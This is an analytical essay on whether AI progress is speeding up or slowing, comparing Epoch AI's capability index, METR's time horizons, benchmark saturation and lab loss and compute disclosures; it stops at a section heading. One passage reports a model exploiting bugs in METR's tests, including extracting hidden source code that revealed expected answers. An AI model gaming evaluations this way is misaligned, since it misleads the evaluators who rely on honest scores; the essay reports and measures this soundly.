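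Suppose the model that scored 88% on the easy benchmark also scores 27% on a harder one with the same slope. The model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. A newer model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark must then be three units above the easy one, even though nobody tested it on the easy one. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together in this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

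The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the equation's predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because only differences on the scale are meaningful, not ratios. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their own scale, along a fairly straight line.

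### What the choice of curve contributes

The step from 88% to 95% equals the step from 27% to 50% only because of σ, the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted just as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. But on the straight line, the step from 88% to 95% is less than a third as big as the step from 27% to 50%, so the size of a late gain depends on which of the two curves is used.

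In practice the disagreement is smaller when there are enough benchmarks, because a model near the top of an easy test is usually in the middle of some harder one, where the S-curve is almost straight. Ho and colleagues also refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median yearly gain was 0.54 units, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few favorable benchmarks.

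A bigger worry is that the equation gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, which it can only shift or stretch. Because of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an honest model can score only about 84%. A model with that score has solved every solvable task, but the equation (with a slope of 1) places it only about 1.7 units above the benchmark, as if it still had plenty of room to improve. At the low end, a model that guesses on a four-option test still gets 25%. Ho and colleagues mention both problems. If hard new benchmarks have more faults than the old ones, the index will underrate the newest models.

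### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same mathematics, but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

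Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks without any. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this equation to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50%, because the bracket is zero when t equals h. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which models usually finish much faster.

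Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On a chart in minutes, that is a curve that shoots upwards. The chart of Ho and colleagues shows a nearly straight line. They compared the two measures on models that had both, and found that

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

fitted well (R² = 0.85). Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so 0.55 units a year means a horizon about 7.6 times as long each year. Anyone who holds up one chart as proof of steady progress and the other as proof of an explosion is therefore mostly comparing two vertical axes.

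METR's tests can also produce a plateau. Gregory Lewis, writing in August 2026 on a contract with the research organisation Forethought, found that each time the horizon doubles, the score on METR's set of tasks rises by about 6 percentage points. The score therefore rises in a straight line while the horizon, measured in minutes, grows exponentially. The score must flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the models keep improving.

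### From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, which it added two months later, at 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the increase of 426 is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings (log₂(719 / 293)), compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

Neither number is a very reliable measure of these two models. When METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.5, its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks are left out. A handful of research-engineering tasks account for almost all of that drop. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes little.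 If that is also true of Opus 4.5, the step between the two models shrinks from 1.3 doublings to a little over half a doubling. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

Changing the test can affect results as much as changing the model. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This widened the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, at least as much as the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, even though the models hadn't changed.

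The time horizon can even rank a better result below a worse one. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strict improvement on its real results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The order of two models can also depend on the success rate chosen. At 50%, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had published when it came out. At 80%, its horizon was only 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 32 minutes.

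METR could avoid such reversals by giving all models the same slope β, which would rank them in the same order at 80% as at 50%. In its comparison of methods, that version also made the best predictions for tasks not used to fit it. But a shared slope can't make up for the lack of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

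### Lewis's argument that there is no true scale

Lewis goes further and argues that no present measure is an interval scale of AI capability, so people who say AI is improving exponentially and people who say it is hitting a wall both lack the measure they need. Benchmark scores rank models but don't show how much more capable one is than another, just as someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. The ECI has intervals, but they come from the assumed curve. Even a perfect scale of how well models answer benchmark questions would measure only that, and general capability could rise faster or slower than benchmark performance.

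The time horizon is measured in minutes, which are a real unit, but Lewis argues that its exponential growth may come from how the time people need increases with difficulty. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer questions find that differences in ability and difficulty tend to multiply the time. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, a model that improves by equal steps will have a horizon that keeps doubling. Lewis also argues that capability can't be proportional to minutes, because the jump from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, a routine update, would then outweigh all earlier progress in computing.

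The evidence supports a good part of this. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors repairs to make to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, but few would say that the maintainers are 18 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of human time at least adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. He let the data determine how difficulty varies with human time, and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Fithian's difficulty scale is also an item response model with its own curve, so his result shows that the two scales disagree without showing which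 one is right.

An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If a series of models approached that point at a steady pace, their horizons would eventually grow faster than any exponential. The chart would show an acceleration only because it measures progress in task length.

But the reductio works only against someone who equates capability with minutes, and METR doesn't. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as an intuitive way to express benchmark results in human terms, and warns that doubling it doesn't double how much work AI can automate. METR cares much more about the long-run rate, one doubling every six or seven months, than about any single model. That rate describes growth in the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. If the doubling time went from seven months to twenty,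 we could conclude that progress on those tasks had slowed without needing a theory of capability.

Epoch AI's defence is weaker where it relies on impressiveness. It calls the ECI linear and says that "in theory" a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though it adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. But people's impressions don't match the index. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-3 is at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the second jump was about 1.6 times the first. Lewis, counting in minutes, puts it at about 30 times. Yet many users found GPT-5 the smaller advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the advance feel smaller, or that they were themselves misled by sparse data on GPT-3. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't conclude from the benchmark scores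 that the users were wrong.

Epoch AI could make a better argument. In its equation, one unit of capability always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor, so equal steps on the index have equal effects that anyone can check. The equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A bend in the index is therefore a prediction about test scores. But the bend may come from the choice of tests rather than from the models, because the equation reduces different skills to one number. Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Adding more coding benchmarks raises Claude's score on the index. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to address this by giving each model four abilities,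 but progress can then speed up on one axis and slow down on another, and someone has to decide how much each counts.

Lewis is right about "AI capability" in general, but his argument is much weaker against claims about something specific. He concedes that using a different curve would not change the broad shape of the ECI trend, and that people can often tell a very large gap from a small one without any scale. He also recommends arguing about concrete questions in their own units wherever possible.

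### Units that matter in themselves

Working time is one such unit, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but the results can depend on whose time is counted. If contractors always took ten times as long as maintainers, choosing one group over the other would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But the ratio can change with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long the tasks would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think the estimates were too short for the easiest tasks, which made the older models look worse and the growth look faster. This may explain the whole difference between the two doubling times.

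Money has equal steps by definition. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,400 freelance software jobs, uses the jobs' real prices, which total more than $1 million. A tester could chart how many dollars' worth of work each new model completes, and a bend in that chart would matter to an employer. However, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and METR can't explain why. Dollars can therefore measure the value of the work, but not its difficulty. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad available, even though a company's revenue also depends on its prices, its competitors and how quickly customers change their habits.

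The neatest way around the problem is to choose a fixed score on an unchanging test, say 80%, and record each year the least money or computing needed to reach it. Checking whether a model has reached 80% only requires ranking scores, and dollars and units of computing have a true zero. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But they fitted the relation between computing and capability on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the possible values range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. When they instead looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing, their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

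So the unit is sound, though the estimate is still very rough. But a falling cost for a fixed score is evidence only about abilities that some model already has. Developers could keep making last year's abilities cheaper without the best model improving, so someone who believes AI has hit its limits could accept every point on a chart of falling costs.

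## How large a slowdown or speed-up could today's data detect?

Even when both sides accept a scale, a change of pace has to stand out from the ordinary scatter of models around the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looks for such a change in four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
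- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from FrontierMath, an older test called MATH Level 5, mock AIME papers and results from the site MathArena
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line, which means constant progress. Two others are a line with at most one bend and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five get steeper with time, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

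A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date (June 2024 for the ECI) and measured the forecast error over the next six months, a window it had chosen beforehand. It repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out. Its main conclusions also held for different selections of models, such as only those that set a record, or only the numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

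Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

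Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real change in the trend.

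Several of the steepening curves forecast almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a lot for predicting future progress, because a pair of lines means that progress sped up once, while a hyperbola means that it keeps getting faster. All the measures contain just one big change, in 2024, which is little evidence for choosing between the curves.

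The study would also have been poor at detecting a slowdown. Five of the eight curves can only bend upwards, and none levels off. The line with one bend might have followed a slowdown in early 2026 if its only bend had not already fallen in 2024.

### Did the models change, or the tests?

Lewis (2026) offers a rival explanation in *General capability*, an essay that disputes whether AI capability has a true scale. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are best at. Adding these benchmarks made the ECI depend more on reasoning and less on everything else, so reasoning models would rise faster on it partly because the index had shifted towards their strengths. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people who write benchmarks want to separate the newest models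 from each other and so test what those models are good at.

Lewis found a possible trace of this in the slopes of the ECI's benchmarks, which show how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability. The slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep if he turns off a setting that holds the slopes down.

Lewis suspects a similar flaw in METR's time horizon, which combines a set of very short tasks, each a single software action, with a set of longer ones that require many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of completing a ten-step task. If its reliability per step rises to 95%, that chance rises to 60%. A gain of 5 points on the short task becomes 25 points on the long one, so steady progress will look faster once models have got past the short tasks. In METR's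 data, scores start to climb faster at around 25%, which is about where the short tasks run out. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon have the same flaw, so the bend in one doesn't confirm the bend in the other.

Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones suggests another way to get a false bend, though it can't be the whole explanation. Horizons would rise quickly through that range even if models were improving steadily. The best models crossed it at about the right time to explain the bend, since METR (2026) puts GPT-4, from 2023, at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at an hour. But the fast growth should then have ended at around 30 minutes, and it didn't. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has a horizon of about 17 hours. That is about four more doublings in 14 months, or one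 every three and a half months. This doesn't rule out Lewis's version, because all the later tasks are long.

WeirdML doesn't settle the dispute. Epoch AI can argue that developers haven't trained for that kind of task, and Lewis can argue that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope that never changed. Lewis also thinks the bend in the mathematics index may be smaller than the one in the ECI, as his theory would predict, but he admits this may be wishful thinking. He calls his overall account consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

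Three kinds of evidence would help to decide:

- **Where the bend falls.** If METR's tasks cause it, every series of models should speed up on passing a score of about 25%, whatever the date and whether or not the models reason. A developer whose models got there a year late should show the bend a year late. If reasoning causes it, the bend should come with each developer's first reasoning model.
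- **A constant mix of tests.** Someone could refit the ECI with the same balance of subjects and slopes before and after 2024, and run the older models on the newer tests to fill the gaps. Ho and colleagues left out benchmarks at random, which doesn't correct for a tilt that most of the new ones share.
- **The same model with and without reasoning.** Some models let the user turn reasoning down or off. If it also helps a lot on tests written before 2024 that still have room at the top, the new tests didn't create the gain.

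Lewis's numbers look too small to explain the whole speed-up. Even if a test with twice the slope made progress look twice as fast, that would explain a doubling of pace but not a tripling. This assumption is generous, because the ECI's equation already allows for differences in slope. The best guess for now is that progress in checkable subjects did speed up in 2024, though the tests may exaggerate how much.

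### When a flat line means the test has run out

The tests can also produce a false slowdown, usually because they saturate and the best models' scores bunch together near the top. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared public scores up to March 2026. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified looked equal on coding, with scores only 1.3 points apart, and chance alone could easily produce a larger gap on 500 tasks. The same five were 9.1 points apart on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

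Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, taking most of them from developers' reports. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest achievable score. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, they call it stagnation. Only stagnation that lasts is evidence that AI has hit its limits.

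Their index of saturation unfortunately can't tell these two cases apart. It is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When the top five are close together, R is near 0 and S is near 1. The formula takes the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a tie at 30% counts as much as a tie at 95%.

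Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. The share depends heavily on one cautious setting. To stop the size of a test from dominating the result, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the best model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 78%, S is 0.97, which is very high. With the full 500 questions in the formula, S would be about 0.55, which is only moderate. So "nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated" is true on this definition, but a less cautious one would give a lower figure.

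The study also compared how well different kinds of benchmark resist saturation. Age seems to matter, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests resisted saturation better, but this is partly because the saturation formula includes the number of questions. Tests written by experts resisted it better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Asking for free answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

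Keeping the questions private didn't help prevent saturation either, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. This result isn't an argument against private tests, because their purpose is to keep answers out of the training data, and models that really improve will eventually get everything right on a private test too.

Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. SWE-bench Verified went from useful to nearly useless between two of Stanford HAI's yearly reports, and a chart that still uses it will show a plateau even if models keep improving.

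### The margin of error on a single model

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it also becomes unmeasurable when METR lacks tasks hard enough to make a model fail. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom. At one doubling every 105 days, that is about nine months of progress. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, from METR's data in October 2026, and at that rate the interval covers more than eleven months.

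Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and none took over 30. Here are the latest models in that October data:

| Model | Release | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
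| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

The apparent trend depends on which rows are compared. From the first row to the last, the horizon grows by 1.8 doublings in five months, but GPT-5.4 came out a month after Opus 4.6 with less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. All six intervals include nine hours, so the intervals alone don't rule out that nothing improved in those five months.

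That would be too pessimistic, because all the models took the same tasks and so share much of the error. If METR's long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, all six horizons are too high, but their order may still be right. Comparing two models task by task can reveal a difference that the overlapping intervals hide. Still, METR's own staff tell people not to rely on single results. In a comment on Opus 4.6 quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it is really hard to tell capability levels apart in this range.

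The choice of tasks is the biggest source of error, and METR (2026) estimates that it can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of the time, one person's timed attempt is within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. In March 2026 it fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated the newest horizons more than the older ones, making progress look a little too fast.

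Cheating can matter more than all of these. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took METR's tests, it exploited bugs in them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours if METR throws out the attempts that involved cheating
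- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for measuring honest work, but it could underrate a model that would have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

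The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have hired better people for the harder tasks, which could still bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

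Changing the tasks has a bigger effect. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated pace by about a quarter, mostly because of the change in tasks.

METR changed them again in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published new estimates using much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is evidence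 of a weakness but not of a plateau, and METR will have to repeat the test with later models to find out whether judgment is improving slowly or quickly.

### How long could a halt stay hidden?

Suppose that progress stopped completely with Mythos Preview, and that every later frontier model was exactly as good. METR would keep measuring about 17 hours, with an upper limit of about 55. The old trend, at one doubling every 129 days, would take about 214 days to get from 17 hours to 55. For the first seven months, then, a new model's result would be compatible with both a halt and the old trend. In general the wait is

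t = g · T / |1 − r|

where g is the distance from the estimate to the edge of its interval, in doublings (1.66 here), T is the old doubling time, and r is the new pace as a fraction of the old one. If the pace falls by half, the gap opens half as fast and the wait doubles.

Another way is to fit a new line to the models released after the suspected change and compare its slope with the old one. METR's doubling time of 131 days has a 95% interval from 107 to 161, based on a little under three years of models. If models keep coming out at a steady rate, the error in a slope is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power of 1.5, which gives a rough estimate of how long the new record must be to detect a change.

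| Change of pace | Wait, judging by one new model | Wait, judging by a new trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 11 months |
| Half the old pace | 14 months | 19 months |
| Three quarters of the old pace | 28 months | about 3½ years |

These waits are right only if METR has enough long tasks to measure the new models as precisely as it measured Mythos Preview. The waits in the first column also depend on treating the old trend as better known than it is, and the calculations leave out other benchmarks, which could help. A speed-up might be detectable sooner than a slowdown, because the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is closer to the estimate than the upper end is. But on METR's old tasks, a speed-up would have put models straight into the range above 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable.

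Publication adds to the delay. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, so the models that are hardest to measure, often the best ones, can be missing. METR added no new model to its page between 8 May and early October 2026, so the chart would have looked the same all summer if progress had stopped in April.

It would therefore take about a year of public data to show a complete halt, a year and a half or more to show that the pace had halved, and around three years to show that it had dropped by a quarter. But results from a single better model can disprove a halt on the day they come out.

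By this standard, the people who declared a slowdown within weeks of GPT-5's release spoke much too early, as did those who saw a new acceleration in Opus 4.6 after two and a half months. The 2024 change was large enough, and has lasted long enough, to count as a real change in the measurements, whatever caused it. The latest change doesn't meet the standard, because the new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within the uncertainty range of the October estimate (129 days, with a range of 104 to 158), and METR changed the tasks in between.

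## What can be concluded when companies withhold the evidence?

AI companies can find out in less than a year whether their own progress has slowed. They can watch the loss during a training run, and they score new models on internal tests months before anyone outside hears of the models. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs.

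Outsiders lack the unreleased models, figures for how much compute went into each model, internal test results, and records of failed training runs. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its own models, mentions a "Model 2" that the company meant to use only internally and that is therefore missing from charts of released models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the successor to Mythos Preview. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap equal to about a month of progress.

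These gaps matter most for the claim that scaling has reached its limits. Testing it requires the loss and compute for a whole series of runs, including those the company abandoned. Suppose a developer trains ten models, and seven land on the predicted curve while three miss it. If it scraps those three, outsiders will see only the runs that fit the prediction. A leak can mislead in the other direction, because a run may also miss the curve due to a software bug, and a news story about it would look like evidence that scaling had reached its limits.

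### Loss curves, but no compute

For years, outsiders had rough estimates of compute and almost no loss figures, until Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training loss on 22 November 2026. His figures ran from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and included one unreleased model. He proposed that companies set common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, who had described scaling laws at OpenAI in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

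Loss falls over time in both charts. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones, and its capability score is well above Fable 5.2's, Anthropic's best released model. If the charts are accurate, pre-training has not stopped improving at either company.

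But the charts plot loss against the date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. Better data and better algorithms also lower the loss, so a company's curve could keep falling even if increasing scale helped less than predicted. The scaling version of the claim is therefore still untested. The two companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

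Kaplan warns against judging a model's capability by its loss, and some of his best examples are OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the finished version of Orion, the model whose modest gains set off talk in November 2024 that AI had hit a wall. It predicts text clearly better than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because its gains came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and isn't reflected in the loss. So pre-training did make Orion better, but reinforcement learning was adding more. Only OpenAI can tell whether Orion's loss was as low as its compute should have made it.

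### When the compute estimates are wrong

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

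Errors in such estimates can make rising returns look like diminishing ones. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute once raised a developer's score by 15 points. Outsiders believe the next model used ten times more compute than the last, see a gain of only 10 points, and conclude that returns are falling. If the developer really used only three times as much, that is about half of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48), and the gain works out at 21 points per tenfold increase. Returns would then have risen, probably because better algorithms produced much of the gain.

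If every compute estimate were three times too high, the ratio between any two models would still be right and the argument would hold. The argument fails if the overestimate grows over time. We can't tell from Kaplan's general statement which of these happened, but it is easy to imagine the overestimate growing. An outsider who assumed that compute kept rising at its old rate while Anthropic stayed below 10²⁶ would be further off each year. Overestimating compute also makes algorithms look less efficient than they are, so it can also lead optimists to underrate progress.

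A sceptic could answer that Anthropic keeps its runs small because bigger ones no longer bring worthwhile gains. This is consistent with McCandlish crediting improved algorithms for many of the recent gains. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to train a much larger model with today's algorithms and compare its loss with the prediction. Kaplan's disclosure removes one common argument for a wall, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

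Some outsiders suspected that the jump to Mythos Preview came from a rise in training compute and might therefore be temporary. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post points out that Mythos and Fable may well be among those above 10²⁶. Outsiders can't check this, though METR has since seen Anthropic's compute figures.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at what a company knows about its own pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly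 for analysing the data.

METR compared how fast AECI scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
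|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the 95% interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and other assumptions gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, which was also the problem with choosing the shape of the curve.

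The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the argument about AI in general. METR says it may be lower than 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before late 2025, which would make its later pace look better. A company catching up with its competitors can double its pace without the frontier moving any faster.

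In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data from public models can still be explained as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. That explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Both readings were reasonable on the public evidence, because outsiders couldn't see the data that counted against a single jump.

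AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower, covering only well-specified tasks, and its team was not unanimous. METR had not asked to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

### Why did Anthropic speed up?

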